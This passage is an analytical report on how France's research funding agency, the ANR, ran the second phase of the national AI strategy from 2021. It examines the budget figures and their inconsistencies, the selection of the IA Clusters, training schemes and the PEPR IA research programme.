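# The Agence nationale de la recherche in the second phase of France's AI strategy, from 2021

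## The ANR, the funding system and the first phase of the strategy

The Agence nationale de la recherche (ANR) is the French public agency that funds research projects. It awards grants by competition, and since 2010 it has also distributed large sums of investment money for the State. France has had a national strategy for artificial intelligence (AI) since March 2018. On 8 November 2021 the government announced the strategy's second phase, with about €1.5 billion of public money for training, research and the spread of AI in the economy. The money comes from France 2030, a €54 billion national investment plan that also pays for small nuclear reactors, electric cars and rocket launchers. The ANR came to run the largest part of the second phase.

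The agency holds this position more because of how France has organised public investment since 2010 than because of AI. Under this system, ministers and their staff decide what to support, and a handful of public bodies distribute the money.

### One agency, two jobs

The State set up the ANR in 2005 and placed it under the ministry for research. Two of its officials, Martine Garnier and Frédéric Precioso, described its work to a parliamentary inquiry in April 2021 (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 62*, 2021). Every year the agency publishes an action plan with its calls for projects and its research priorities. Researchers apply, other researchers judge the applications, and the winners receive grants. The ministry funds this work through a yearly subsidy. About three quarters of the grant money goes through a single "generic call" open to every field, according to Hcéres, the body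 that evaluates French research institutions.

AI is a priority theme of the generic call, and the agency sometimes opens narrower competitions beside it. In January 2024, for instance, it published the call *Thématiques Spécifiques en Intelligence Artificielle (TSIA)* (2024), whose keywords included 6G networks and software engineering. Applicants had three months to respond. A typical project is small, such as one the agency supported in 2018 by the University of Rouen, the computing research institute Inria and the company Netatmo, to build systems that can interpret the sounds around them.

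The ANR's other job began in 2010 with the first Programme d'investissements d'avenir (PIA), a €35 billion State investment programme. Three more followed, and the government later made the last, PIA4, part of France 2030. The ANR acts as an "operator" for these programmes: it runs calls, signs contracts and pays out money from the State's investment plan, not from its own budget. An agreement between the State and the ANR sets each programme's objectives and governance.

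In February 2025, just before the Paris AI summit, the ANR published totals for its AI funding in both capacities in a press release, *L'IA en France* (2025). Under its own action plan, it had funded more than 720 AI projects between 2018 and 2024, for nearly €340 million. As an operator, it had 161 "projects, programmes and actions" that concerned AI wholly or in part, and State support for their AI-related work came to €938 million. The average was a little under €500,000 per project under the action plan and nearly €6 million for each of the 161 operations supported by the investment money, which pays for institutes and degree courses as well as research.

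The ANR's figure of €938 million includes the earlier PIA programmes, which paid for AI institutes in the first phase, and projects in which AI is only one component. It cannot be the agency's share of the second phase, because France's national audit court, the Cour des comptes, found in *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025) that all the operators together had committed only €830 million to that phase by 30 June 2025, almost five months after the ANR published its total.

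In the first phase, the government funded the AI strategy through both of the ANR's funding channels. The Ministère de l'Enseignement supérieur et de la Recherche announced in *Stratégie nationale de recherche en IA* (2018) that the government would add €100 million, earmarked for AI, to the ANR's ordinary budget by 2022. In the second phase, the strategy's whole budget came from France 2030.

### Who decides, and who hands out the money

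The State could not distribute the money itself, because the finance law that created the PIA requires it to go through operators. Géraldine Leveau explained this to a committee of deputies in May 2025 as deputy head of the Secrétariat général pour l'investissement (SGPI), the office under the Prime Minister that steers France 2030. The law names two operators and a decree adds ten, but the government decided to keep to four for France 2030, as News Tank, a news service for education and research, reported in *France 2030* (2025). The first three PIA programmes had left the government with 110 agreements, each with its own committees and management fees. Bruno Bonnell, the head of the SGPI, gave the deputies a more practical reason for using operators. His office had 70 operational staff, and the plan had drawn between 25,000 and 30,000 applications.

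The ANR is the operator for higher education and research. Bpifrance, the public investment bank, deals mainly with companies. The other two are the Caisse des Dépôts, a public financial institution that acts here through its arm for local investment, the Banque des Territoires, and ADEME, the agency for the ecological transition. (Four is a slight simplification. In its accounts to 30 September 2025, the Secrétariat général pour l'investissement's *Bilan financier de France 2030* (2026), the SGPI also lists a little over €1 billion under the civil aviation authority.)

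For AI, a decision starts with the national coordinator, an official in the economy ministry who has a deputy and hardly any other staff. The coordinator chairs a steering committee and a strategic committee, both monthly. The ANR and Bpifrance have sat on the strategic committee, with the SGPI and the main ministries, since it began in October 2021. The strategic committee settles the administrations' position before the monthly meeting of a ministerial committee for digital technology. In March 2022, France 2030 had fourteen such ministerial committees, each under the ministers responsible and with at least six outside experts (Secrétariat général pour l'investissement, 2022). Once the ministerial committee approves a project, the SGPI signs a formal investment decision.

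Above €15 million, two more approvals are needed, one from the Prime Minister and one from an executive committee of France 2030 made up of the heads of the ministry departments concerned. The Cour des comptes found that this stage takes several months. The SGPI describes a simpler process, in which a jury selects the winners and the Prime Minister validates them, whatever the amount. Its *Rapport d'activité 2025* records 472 decisions of the Prime Minister that year. The two accounts are probably compatible, since the SGPI belongs to the Prime Minister's services and may well sign in the Prime Minister's name. The threshold adds a further round of scrutiny, which causes a delay.

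The operator's work runs alongside this chain and continues long after it. For a programme in its charge, the ANR:

1. publishes the call and receives the applications;
2. assembles an international jury to judge them;
3. proposes a list of winners to the Prime Minister;
4. signs the contracts, once the decision is made, and pays the money in instalments;
5. checks that the winners carry out their contracts, and has independent experts review the programme while it is still running.

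Bpifrance follows similar steps but does not use outside experts or juries, according to the Cour des comptes. The State influences the outcome by setting the terms of each call. Bonnell told the deputies that the SGPI never changes a jury's decision on individual candidates, and that doing so would be a serious mistake.

The ANR therefore has less power than its totals suggest. It does not write the policy or choose the winners on its own authority, and the chairman of the 2021 hearing wrongly introduced it as the body in charge of steering the national AI strategy. Its influence is over details of the process. For example, when candidates for the first AI institutes prepared their final bids, the ANR told each of them the most the State would pay.

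### Programmed, committed and paid

Three sums can describe the same measure, and public debate often confuses them. Programmed money is what the government has set aside for the measure. Committed money is what it has promised to particular recipients in a signed decision. Paid money is what has reached those recipients' accounts.

Suppose the government sets aside €100 million for a call for university AI centres. The jury picks four projects, and a signed decision grants them €80 million over five years. The ANR signs the contracts and transfers a first instalment of €16 million. The measure can then be reported as €100 million programmed, €80 million committed or €16 million paid. Its payment rate is 20% of the commitments, or 16% of the programmed budget.

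The choice of divisor also matters for the real figures. For the second phase as a whole, the Cour des comptes reported €1,055 million programmed, €830 million committed and €289 million paid on 30 June 2025. The 35% rate of use it quotes is the share of commitments that the operators had paid. As a share of the programmed budget, the rate is 27%. Some of the shortfall in payments is normal, because a five-year project draws its money over five years. The court attributes the rest to the late start of most measures, which is reasonable, since a plan that had paid out steadily since 2021 would have paid out more by mid-2025.

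The State can also cancel programmed funding. In the 2021 hearing, Garnier told the deputies about a €77 million research programme on digital technology in education, with three research institutions already chosen to lead it. The Prime Minister announced its launch that October, but the State later cancelled it, after more than two years of preparatory work.

The SGPI also tracks the signing of contracts with recipients, which comes between commitment and payment. Across all of France 2030, it counted €39.1 billion committed by 30 September 2025, €32.6 billion under contract and €15.5 billion paid. AI was therefore not unusual in having far more money committed than paid.

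### What the first phase left behind

President Macron presented the original strategy on 29 March 2018, after a report by the mathematician and deputy Cédric Villani, and promised €1.5 billion for AI over the presidential term. The money was to come from existing sources, including two PIA programmes, ministry budgets, an innovation fund and a fund for modernising the administration. This let the government move quickly but made the spending very hard to follow. When auditors from the Cour des comptes asked for the accounts years later, the officials responsible struggled to produce consistent figures. Subject to that caveat, the court put spending for 2018–2022 at €1,527 million programmed and just under €1.3 billion committed.

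The money also moved between purposes. AI research received €588 million instead of the planned €445 million, while support for AI in the economy received €114 million instead of €390 million. Defence received €366 million, which the armed forces ministry managed more or less on its own.

The main research measure was a network of four interdisciplinary AI institutes, the 3IA institutes, in Paris, Grenoble, Toulouse and Nice. Inria coordinated the research strand, and the ANR handled the competition and the contracts. An international jury chose the four institutes in April 2019. Together they host 150 research chairs, which are posts or grants built around a leading researcher and a team. The government set aside €100 million for the institutes in 2018. By spring 2021 they had been allotted about €75 million, with more to follow if the jury was satisfied at a later review. The State was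 to cover a third of the cost, companies another third, and universities, research bodies and sometimes local authorities the rest.

The third of the funding expected from companies was the uncertain part. The Nice institute's planned budget was €51.5 million, according to papers published by the Assemblée nationale, and industrial partners had promised €14.52 million of it, or 28%. That amount could change a good deal from year to year, and only contributions that the ANR accepted and validated counted.

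Accounts differ on how quickly the institutes started. Precioso, the ANR's scientific lead for AI, told the deputies that all four were at work by September 2019, although their agreements with the State were not final until July 2020. The Cour des comptes dates their effective start to 2021 and thinks the delay risked leaving them with outdated research plans. Researchers can begin before a contract is signed, and their first seminar may come before their first full year of funded work. The later date is more useful for tracking the funding.

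The auditors' deeper objection was that the jury had given more weight to the written proposals than to the strength of the institutions behind them, and so had left out a major university, Paris-Saclay. Funding ran for only four years, and for some time it was unclear what would follow. The ANR eventually ran another competition, IA Clusters, as part of the second phase.

Inria and the ANR launched a call for individual chairs to reach researchers outside the four cities, and 43 of 170 applicants succeeded. Many of these chairs went to centres without the 3IA label, at Paris-Saclay, at Sorbonne University and at the Institut Polytechnique de Paris with the business school HEC. The chairs gave those centres a base from which to compete later. The State also supported 22 of 29 proposed doctoral programmes. The auditors counted about 300 doctoral contracts from the first phase, plus about 100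 theses carried out with companies.

The other lasting acquisition was Jean Zay, a supercomputer that opened near Paris in 2019. It was not an ANR project; the research body CNRS runs it for Genci, the national organisation for high-performance computing. It began with 16 petaflop/s (16 million billion operations a second) and reached 37 by June 2022. Researchers who publish their work openly can generally use it at little or no cost, and demand exceeded capacity after every extension.

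The first phase fell furthest short on training. The government had planned €128 million for higher education below the doctorate but committed none of it. The 3IA institutes did teach, and Inria estimated that the network trained more than 13,000 people a year, but teaching was not their main purpose. Precioso, also a professor at the Université Côte d'Azur, had warned the deputies in 2021 that the goal of doubling the number of AI graduates would be hard to meet without new teaching posts. He said France was "cruelly" short of lecturers in computer science and applied mathematics.

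## What the government announced in November 2021, and how it was revised in 2023

The government designed the second phase to fill many of the gaps left by the first, especially in training. Frédérique Vidal, the minister for higher education and research, and Cédric O, the secretary of state for digital affairs, presented it on 8 November 2021. The details are in a 27-page press kit, the French government's *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2021). Later claims that the phase shrank depend on the kit's figures, several of which are inconsistent with one another.

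The kit lists three aims: to raise the country's skills in AI, to make France a leader in embedded and trustworthy AI, and to speed up the use of AI in the economy. Embedded AI runs in or near a device, such as a car or a factory sensor, rather than in a distant data centre. Trustworthy AI (*IA de confiance*) is the government's term for systems that engineers can test and certify for reliability, robustness, security and explainability. Some passages also include frugal AI, which needs little data, computing power or energy.

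### The targets for 2025

The government aimed to fund at least 2,000 undergraduate students, 1,500 master's students and 200 additional doctorates a year once the programme was fully running. It also wanted to place at least one French institution in the top international ranks and to recruit 15 leading foreign scientists by January 2024.

The technology targets were more ambitious, with France aiming to capture 10–15% of the world market for embedded AI by 2025. The State would also support ten frugal AI projects, launch four demonstrators by the end of 2022 (in cars, aircraft, factories and energy) and deliver three or four European-scale software platforms. To spread AI through the economy, the State would help 400 small and medium-sized companies adopt it and triple the number of AI start-ups created by the end of 2023.

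The kit gives no figure for France's share of the embedded AI market in 2021, so nobody could have measured progress towards the 10–15% target. Other targets were inconsistent across the documents published that day. The target of 400 companies becomes 500 later in the kit, and the accompanying press release, the French government's *Nouvelle phase de la stratégie nationale d'intelligence artificielle* (2021), gives a different deadline, 2025, for tripling start-ups.

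### Why talent, embedded AI and trustworthy AI

The French government put talent first because companies could not find enough trained people. It cited a European study, according to which the shortage of data specialists could double to 160,000 by 2025, and a forecast that jobs in data science and AI would grow by 60% in five years in digital engineering and consulting alone. It feared that the shortage would hold back adoption of AI in every sector. Nearly two thirds of the money for "massive" training, €500 million, would go to a few leading institutions to help them become world-class and take in more students. A further €276 million would expand AI courses across the country, including undergraduate courses and courses that combine AI with subjects such as law or health.

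The argument for embedded AI was that no company, including the largest foreign technology groups, yet dominated the market. The government expected sales of specialised chips to triple by 2025, to more than $50 billion. It also cited a European Commission estimate that central cloud services handled about 80% of data flows and local processing 20%, and that these proportions could reverse within five years. France had strong research in electronics, and its carmakers, defence companies and network operators were likely customers.

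These were sensible reasons for entering the market, but they do not justify the target. A 10–15% share of a $50 billion market would mean $5–7.5 billion in sales, which is a lot to expect within four years from €265 million of public money. The sales figures are rough because the market estimate covers only chips. In 2025 the Cour des comptes found that large companies were adopting embedded AI quickly, while French hardware suppliers still struggled to stand out from foreign competitors and to raise money.

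The government gave both safety and commercial reasons for funding trustworthy AI. AI was entering systems that could affect people's lives, and manufacturers needed ways to certify it before relying on it in aircraft or power grids. The European Union had proposed the regulation that became the AI Act, and companies would need technical tools to meet its requirements for "high-risk" uses. According to an interim report by the consultancy EY, which the government cited, applications that required trust accounted for €52 billion of the €80 billion in private AI investment in nine major industries in 2021. France already had Confiance.ai, a €45 million programme from the first phase in which Airbus, Renault, Thales and others developed tools for certifying AI. The new money would pay to test those tools in real conditions and to build a partnership with German industry.

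The research priorities followed the same choices. Three public research bodies, the CEA, the CNRS and Inria, would lead work on embedded and frugal AI, decentralised AI, trustworthy AI in critical systems and the mathematical foundations of the field. The topics under trustworthy AI include the alignment of a system's operation with its "objective functions", the formal goals its designers set. Alignment therefore appeared early in French policy, a year before ChatGPT, but in a narrow sense, since alignment researchers also ask whether the formal goal captures what people want. The kit lists the topic alongside robustness, explainability, bias and cybersecurity, with no budget of its own.

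Generative AI is not among the priorities, although the kit describes a project led by the start-up Hugging Face to train a giant multilingual language model on the Jean Zay supercomputer, the largest project the machine was then supporting. The kit presents this project as an achievement of the first phase, and no part of the second phase is built around it.

### The budget and its arithmetic

The kit divides the money among five strands, in millions of euros:

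| Strand | Public | Private | European | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Research | 134 | – | – | 134 |
| Embedded and decentralised AI | 265 | 310 | 60 | 635 |
| Trustworthy AI | 111 | 105 | 10 | 226 |
| Diffusion in the economy | 259 | 86 | 16 | 361 |
| Skills and talent | 776 | 5 | – | 781 |
| **Total** | **1,545** | **506** | **86** | **2,137** |

Half of the public money was for skills. The government expected private money to go mainly to embedded AI, where companies would pay more than the State.

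In the table, the public money was to come from three sources: €557 million from PIA4, €700 million from France 2030 for training, and €288 million from ministry budgets, local authorities and European funds. These add up to €1,545 million. Nine pages later, the text puts the PIA4 contribution at €648 million, which would raise the total to €1,636 million.

The French government repeated both versions in its press release. One sentence gives the PIA4 contribution as €557 million, and the next gives €228 million for 2021–2022 and €420 million for 2023–2025, which add up to €648 million. The kit gives €329 million for the later years, so the whole discrepancy is in the money planned after 2022. The higher figure may be left over from an earlier draft. The kit describes the €265 million for embedded AI as 40% of the PIA4 money, which is about right for €648 million (41%) but not for €557 million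 (48%).

The government's headline total of €2.22 billion is also about €83 million more than the sum of the table's figures. Counting the €86 million of European money twice would give €2,223 million, which rounds to the headline. The government did not publish its calculation, so this is an inference, but the mistake would have been easy to make because the text includes European funds among the public sources, while the table lists them in a separate row. Using the higher PIA4 figure instead fits less well, since it would give €2,228 million, or €2.23 billion.

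There are smaller discrepancies too:

- Public money for trustworthy AI is €111 million in the table and €80 million in the text. Only €111 million is compatible with the strand's total of €226 million.
- Training is 50% of the public money in one passage and 56% in another. The table gives 50%.
- The four measures described under diffusion come to €162 million of public money, although the strand has €259 million.

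The press release also promised that investment in trustworthy AI would rise "from 45 to 271" million euros. The larger number appears to be a cumulative total, adding €226 million in new money to the €45 million already given to Confiance.ai. Companies were to provide nearly half of the new money.

Neither document names the ANR. The kit mentions Bpifrance only in passages about first-phase aid to companies and in a reference to its survey of start-ups. The government thus announced how much each strand would receive but did not divide the money between operators, so any such division of the €1,545 million is a later reconstruction.

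### The revision of 2023

The government changed the programme in 2023 because it had to find savings within France 2030 and because generative AI had become a priority after the release of ChatGPT. According to the Cour des comptes, France had only one company working on generative AI models at the start of 2023, and its dependence on foreign technology seemed almost complete. The national coordinator added generative AI to the strategy, stopped some measures that had produced little and reduced others.

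Official announcements in June 2023 gave no sign of a smaller budget. On 13 June, a slide presentation by the deputy national coordinator, Fabien Le Voyer (2023), *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*, still used the total of €2.2 billion. The government's press release of 16 June repeated it, together with the €1.5 billion of public money. The release followed a speech at the technology fair VivaTech, where President Macron announced more computing power for Jean Zay and a €40 million call for open resources for generative AI, such as training data. The release also included €25 million for IA Booster, a scheme that helps smaller companies adopt AI. According to the Cour des comptes, the 2023 budget revision cut that scheme to €10 million, so at least this part of the revision must have come after mid-June.

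Several calls shrank between Le Voyer's slides of June 2023 and the final programme. The call for embedded AI fell from €155 million to €65.6 million, and funding for demonstrators of frugal AI fell from €40 million to €18.7 million. A €30 million call for trustworthy industrial systems is missing from the final list, while the research programme led by the three public bodies kept its €73 million. The skills call ended with €200 million, compared with €700 million in the slides, but this was probably not a cut of €500 million. The government had planned €700 million for all AI training under France 2030, including €500 million for the university centres that became the IA Clusters, and Le Voyer seems to have listed the whole training budget under the skills call.

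The final programme totalled €1,055 million. Its strands differ from those of 2021, so the table below regroups them for comparison. It combines research and skills, and moves the €80 million for frugal AI demonstrators from diffusion to the group with embedded and trustworthy AI. The comparison is approximate because a few small items, such as support for the software library Scikit-learn, also changed strand. The figures are public money in millions of euros.

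| Strand, regrouped | Announced in 2021 | Final programme |
|---|---:|---:|
| Research, higher education and skills | 910 | 688 |
| Embedded, frugal and trustworthy AI | 456 | 221 |
| Generative AI and computing | 0 | 136 |
| Diffusion and adoption by companies | 179 | 10 |
| **Total** | **1,545** | **1,055** |

Funding for training and research fell by about a quarter, partly because of a cut to the IA Clusters, but its share of the total rose from 59% to 65%. Funding for embedded, frugal and trustworthy AI fell by about half, and support for companies adopting AI almost disappeared.

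The final budget is a third lower than the one announced, as the Cour des comptes says, but the two totals cover different sources. The €1,545 million announced included €288 million from ministries, local authorities and Europe, whereas the final €1,055 million is France 2030 money alone. If PIA4 and France 2030 were to provide €1,257 million, as the lower of the two PIA4 figures implies, the investment money was cut by €202 million, or 16%. With the higher PIA4 figure, the cut was 22%. The State's investment funding therefore fell by a smaller percentage than the totals suggest, and a large part of the apparent fall is other public money that either never arrived or was left out of the later count.

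The court's annual averages also need to be read with caution. The court compares €280 million a year committed in 2023–2025 with €520 million a year originally planned. It calculates the second figure by spreading the announced budget over three years, but the government had presented it as a five-year effort, which would be about €310 million a year.

The cut to adoption support is the hardest to reconcile with the strategy's purpose. Le Voyer said the second phase aimed to spread AI through the economy, and the court found that this remained the guiding aim after the revision, though nobody had clearly formalised it. Yet direct help for companies that wanted to use AI fell to 1% of the budget. Officials had decided that funding promising French AI start-ups would do more for the wider economy than advising individual companies. France 2030 generally supports suppliers of technology over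 its users, and trained graduates and better French products should eventually help companies adopt AI. The court accepted that all the measures were meant to contribute in this way, but concluded that the hoped-for acceleration had not happened.

Trustworthy AI also became a much smaller commitment. The largest item clearly devoted to it in the final programme is €36 million for evaluating the safety of AI models, linked to Inesia, the national institute for AI evaluation and security. The government announced this measure only in January 2025 and had committed none of the money by the end of June. This measure and three first announced in 2024 account for about €104 million of the final budget, so the programme kept changing well after the 2023 revision.

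The government also changed its targets, adopting four indicators in 2024: the number of people with AI qualifications, France's position in international rankings, the money raised by French AI start-ups, and the percentage of companies using AI. It aimed for 50,000 people with AI qualifications by 2025 and 400,000 by 2030. For embedded and trustworthy AI, start-up fundraising replaced the target of a 10–15% world market share. Fundraising is easier to measure, but it is weak evidence of whether French embedded systems are selling or whether anyone can certify them.

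Larger totals continued to circulate after the revision because they covered more than the second phase. In a press release of 22 May 2024, the government cited nearly €2.5 billion of France 2030 money for AI. Its February 2025 brochure, *L'intelligence artificielle au service de nos quotidiens* (2025), gave a figure of €3.3 billion for almost 700 projects in every sector, including health, farming and defence. The entry in the OECD's *National Strategy on AI* (2025) gives about €1 billion for 2022–2025, which is closer to the revised programme.

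### A second phase without an evaluation of the first

The Cour des comptes criticised the government for launching the second phase without an overall evaluation of the first. The press kit called the first phase a success and listed institutes, projects and companies as support, but gave little evidence of results. It also listed €46 million of public money for higher education, although the State had committed none to training below doctoral level.

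In the kit, the government presented its "Challenges IA", in which companies and public bodies set problems for AI developers to solve, as an example of successful support for innovation. When the economy ministry's own enterprise directorate evaluated the scheme, it found that the sponsors adopted the technology in only about one case in ten. This finding would have helped the government plan a phase intended to spread AI through the economy.

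An evaluation in 2021 could have exposed the weak record on training and adoption, though it would probably not have made generative AI a priority. The research bodies consulted widely among scientists when they designed their new programme, from late 2021, and generative AI did not emerge as a priority there either. The court published its evaluation of the first phase's research strand in April 2023, seventeen months after the government had announced the second phase. The first official evaluation of France 2030 followed that June, but did not cover the first phase of the AI strategy.

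## The calls run by the ANR for training and research

Three programmes take up €633 million of the €688 million in the final budget for research, higher education and skills. The IA Clusters have €360 million, the AI part of Compétences et métiers d'avenir (CMA) has €200 million, and the research programme PEPR IA has €73 million. Most of the rest is for research chairs. Universities competed to host the clusters, and education providers bid for CMA money to open new courses. Three public research bodies drew up the first PEPR IA projects after consulting scientists.

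### How the ANR selected the IA Clusters

The IA Clusters are nine university-based centres for AI research and training. In its press release of 16 June 2023, the government promised €500 million for five to ten clusters. It wanted to place at least three French institutions in the world's top 50 for AI and to double the number of engineers and PhDs with advanced AI skills. The clusters were to train everyone from technicians who deploy models to researchers who might design a future general AI.

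The ANR published the call on 15 June 2023. According to *IA Cluster*, the ANR's own account of the competition, the four 3IA institutes could submit full applications directly, while all other candidates first had to send a letter of intent by 17 July. Of the 16 letters sent, 14 were admissible. A committee of State officials and the chairs of the expert panel made a first selection on 26 July, without interviews. Eight full applications followed, making 12 with those of the 3IA institutes.

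The panel that judged them had 16 members. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley known for his work on AI safety, chaired it with Antoine Bordes, a vice-president of the defence company Helsing. Nine of the 16 worked in France, some at companies such as Thales, Owkin and LightOn, so conflicts of interest were likely. One member was a vice-president of the University of Strasbourg, which was a partner in one of the winning bids, and Thales funds two clusters. The ANR checked every member's links to the candidates. Anyone with a conflict, including the chairs and the agency's own staff, could not see the application concerned and had to leave when the panel discussed it.

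Three panel members wrote separate reports on each application, grading it from A to C in nine areas, including training, research, governance, finance, environmental impact and the strength of the institutions behind the bid. The panel then sent each team eight questions, four of which were the same for every team, and gave it a 75-minute hearing. Paris-Saclay, which was left out in the first phase, won a cluster this time.

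After the first hearings the panel approved five applications, rejected three and asked four teams to rework their plans, all of which it later approved. The three rejected applicants were newcomers, so every 3IA institute kept its State support. Candidates that reached the full application stage had a good chance of success. Most unsuccessful candidates had already been eliminated in July 2023, when officials and the panel's chairs chose from short letters.

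### A late cut and a three-year wait

In March 2024, when the panel had almost finished, the State added a step that the call had not provided for. The State had cut the budget and wanted projects to last five years instead of seven. Two teams that were already reworking their plans appeared before the panel again. The committee of officials and panel chairs examined the other seven on paper, and all nine passed.

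The ANR says that the budget fell from €500 million to €360 million, a cut of 28%. The Cour des comptes puts the starting sum at €450 million, which makes the cut 20%. Annual funding for the clusters did not fall on either figure, because the funding period was also shortened from seven years to five. The new budget provides €72 million a year, compared with about €71 million or €64 million under the original plan. The Cour had already objected in April 2023 that four years of funding for the 3IA institutes was too short, and that comparable German centres had longer. It also thinks that the cut made the projects narrower and less ambitious, which is plausible because they were planned for seven years.

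The Prime Minister's decision came on 4 November 2024, three years after the government had announced the measure. Part of the State's explanation, as the Cour des comptes reports it, is that it wanted a rigorous evaluation, with several exchanges between candidates and officials. The dates bear this out only in part:

- The government took 19 months to publish the call.
- The selection took ten months, including seven weeks for the extra step.
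- The decision took another six months after the last recommendations, on 23 April 2024.

Evaluation thus accounts for less than a third of the delay. The court also blames the complexity of France 2030 and the habit of waiting for political announcements at events such as VivaTech, and this explains more. The call came out in the week of VivaTech 2023. President Macron announced the winners on 21 May 2024, the day before the next fair opened and more than five months before the State committed the money. In the meantime, the State paid the 3IA institutes bridging funds so that they could continue their work. (The court also says that the first commitments came two years after candidates submitted their bids. By the ANR's calendar it was about one year after the full applications.)

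### What the clusters receive, and on what terms

The awards range from €20 million to €75 million. AEF info's *Clusters IA* (2024) reported the €75 million award to PRAIRIE-PSAI in Paris when the President announced the results. The Cour des comptes published the percentages in the last column.

| Cluster | Lead institution | Specialities | Award (€m) | Private co-funding |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
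| PRAIRIE-PSAI | Paris Sciences et Lettres | Health, society, digital humanities | 75 | 33% |
| MIAI | Grenoble Alpes | Systems, energy, industry | 70 | 36% |
| Hi! PARIS | Institut Polytechnique de Paris | Economics, management, engineering | 70 | 43% |
| PostGenAI@Paris | Sorbonne University | Law, ethics, health | 35 | 42% |
| ENACT | Lorraine | Human–AI interaction, materials, health | 30 | 48% |
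| DATAIA | Paris-Saclay | Physics, cancer | 20 | 220% |
| ANITI | Toulouse | Aerospace, transport | 20 | 20% |
| 3IA Côte d'Azur | Côte d'Azur | Health, environment | 20 | 222% |
| SequoIA | Rennes | Cybersecurity, environment | 20 | 45% |

The three largest clusters receive 60% of the money, and the four in the Paris region together receive €200 million. The private co-funding rates of 220% and 222% are probably misprints for about 22%. The rules define these rates as shares of a project's total cost, so they cannot exceed 100%. If they were shares of the State's grant, Toulouse's 20% would fall below the minimum. On the corrected figures, six clusters expect companies to pay a third or more of their costs, and three barely reach the required 20%. The court's conclusion that private funding exceeded expectations holds for these six.

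The ANR's *Règlement relatif aux modalités d'attribution des aides* (2023) sets the funding terms. France 2030 pays at most half of a project's cost, excluding overheads, and companies must cover at least a fifth of the total. For a €40 million project, the State pays up to €20 million and companies pay at least €8 million. Universities and other public partners can provide the remaining €12 million, partly by counting the salaries of permanent staff who work on the project. Companies can join a cluster as partners but receive no money from the grant. Partners must sign a consortium agreement within a year, which the ANR uses to check that no aid reaches companies indirectly.

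The grant covers equipment, student grants and the pay of people hired for the project. It also pays up to €50,000 a year to replace lecturers who reduce their teaching to work on the project. It cannot pay the basic salaries of permanent civil servants, who include most French university lecturers.

The salary rule contributes to what may be the clusters' most serious weakness. The Cour des comptes found that the money goes mainly to temporary contracts and hourly teaching, with no assurance that the jobs will continue. A university can hardly keep a degree course running for decades on that basis. It can move permanent posts from other subjects to AI, but this requires a large institution and long-term planning, and private employers offer AI specialists much higher pay. The rule is defensible, because a five-year grant is poorly suited to paying permanent staff, but it means that permanent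 posts have to be funded from another budget. The State designed a remedy, a €40 million scheme called AI Faculty France that would fund research chairs only where universities created permanent posts. By mid-2025 the scheme had no operator and had committed no money, and the government had postponed it to the strategy's third phase.

### Training targets and the first figures from 2026

The clusters aim to train 101,600 people a year by 2030, up from 39,200 in 2023. Most of the increase would come below doctoral level. The number of bachelor's students would rise from 9,000 to 34,000, master's students from 21,000 to 45,000 and people in continuing education from 7,000 to 19,000. The number of doctoral students would rise from 2,200 to 3,600.

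The Cour des comptes describes the target as more than 100,000 graduates a year, but the figures probably count enrolled students. The French government's *Bilan d'impacts du plan France 2030 à mi-parcours (2021-2025)*, published in 2026, reports only about 600 AI theses a year from its investment in AI research. If each thesis takes three or four years, that would mean roughly 2,000 doctoral students at any one time, close to the baseline of 2,200. If the figures do count enrolled students, well under 100,000 people would finish a course each year, even if the clusters met their target.

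The ANR planned to measure the clusters' first results in 2026. The government's review of that year puts the number of students at 40,000 a year, almost the same as in 2023, so either the figure is old or the number has hardly grown. The government also reports a 24% rise in the number of AI start-ups around the clusters, but this rise covers 2021 to 2023, before the clusters had any money. It credits the clusters with improving France's position in AI research, although France had already reached third place in the world for AI research and training in 2023. France climbed from thirteenth to fifth in another ranking, the Global AI Index, between September 2024 and September 2025. By then the clusters had only begun to spend their grants, so they can have contributed little.

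The auditors also found that the ANR and Inria still had to work out who would monitor the clusters' performance. In July 2026 the deputy Antoine Valentin submitted a written question asking the government for the results of both phases of the strategy, target by target. He said the post of national AI coordinator had been vacant for eight months, until March 2026.

### New courses through CMA

CMA pays for new or redesigned courses in fields that the government expects to grow, from hydrogen to farming. It also funds studies of the skills that employers lack. A typical AI project is EFELIA Côte d'Azur, which costs €11.9 million, including €8 million from France 2030. Université Côte d'Azur runs it with the local 3IA institute and teaches AI to students in the humanities and natural sciences, as well as to teachers and administrative staff. EFELIA Côte d'Azur is one of four projects that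 the 3IA institutes run under the label École française de l'intelligence artificielle.

The ANR runs CMA jointly with the Caisse des Dépôts, according to the ANR's brochure *Compétences et Métiers d'Avenir (CMA)*. Across all fields, the ANR manages 110 of the 234 projects and a little over €563 million of the €1,318 million awarded. The Cour des comptes, however, lists the ANR as the only operator for the AI part. If the Caisse des Dépôts manages some of the AI courses, the ANR handles less than the full €200 million. The sources also differ on the size of the whole scheme, which is €1.5 billion in the brochure and €2 billion in the audit.

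The AI projects are supposed to train 120,000 people by 2028 and give another 245,000 a basic awareness of the subject. The auditors could not separate future AI specialists from people who learn some AI as part of another subject. Headcounts also vary widely. For 2024, the ANR reports 11,930 people trained in all fields, while the French government reports about 101,000. The lower figure may cover only the ANR's own projects, but these are nearly half of the total, so that alone could not explain the gap. The 3IA institutes now have both CMA projects and clusters, so some students may count towards both sets of targets.

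The Cour des comptes sees a high risk that CMA will scatter its money over many projects without changing how institutions teach. The scheme's own skills studies support this concern, as they found a very large need for AI training across the whole economy. The court concludes that the State should train far more people instead of trying to target sectors more precisely. In 2025 it was too early to say whether the projects would create lasting courses, but the slow pace was already a problem. CMA had been open since late 2021, yet the State had committed only €89 million of the €200 million for AI by mid-2025.

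### Research through the PEPR IA

The PEPR IA funds research that is further from the market. The CEA, the CNRS and Inria chose its nine initial projects by consultation, without an open competition. More than 50 research teams take part. Its three themes follow the 2021 priorities: frugal and embedded AI, trustworthy and distributed AI, and mathematical foundations. According to the Cour des comptes, the work on trust was partly a response to the risk of AI running out of control.

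SAIF, one of the projects on trustworthy AI, uses formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving that a program meets a stated requirement. Engineers already use them on aircraft software. Neural networks are harder to check because their behaviour depends on thousands or billions of numbers set during training, and engineers cannot read these numbers as rules.

A common requirement is local robustness. Suppose a car's vision system correctly labels an image *x* as a pedestrian. The label should stay the same for every image *x′* in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a small amount ε:

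for all *x′* such that |*x′ᵢ* − *xᵢ*| ≤ ε for every pixel *i*, label(*x′*) = label(*x*).

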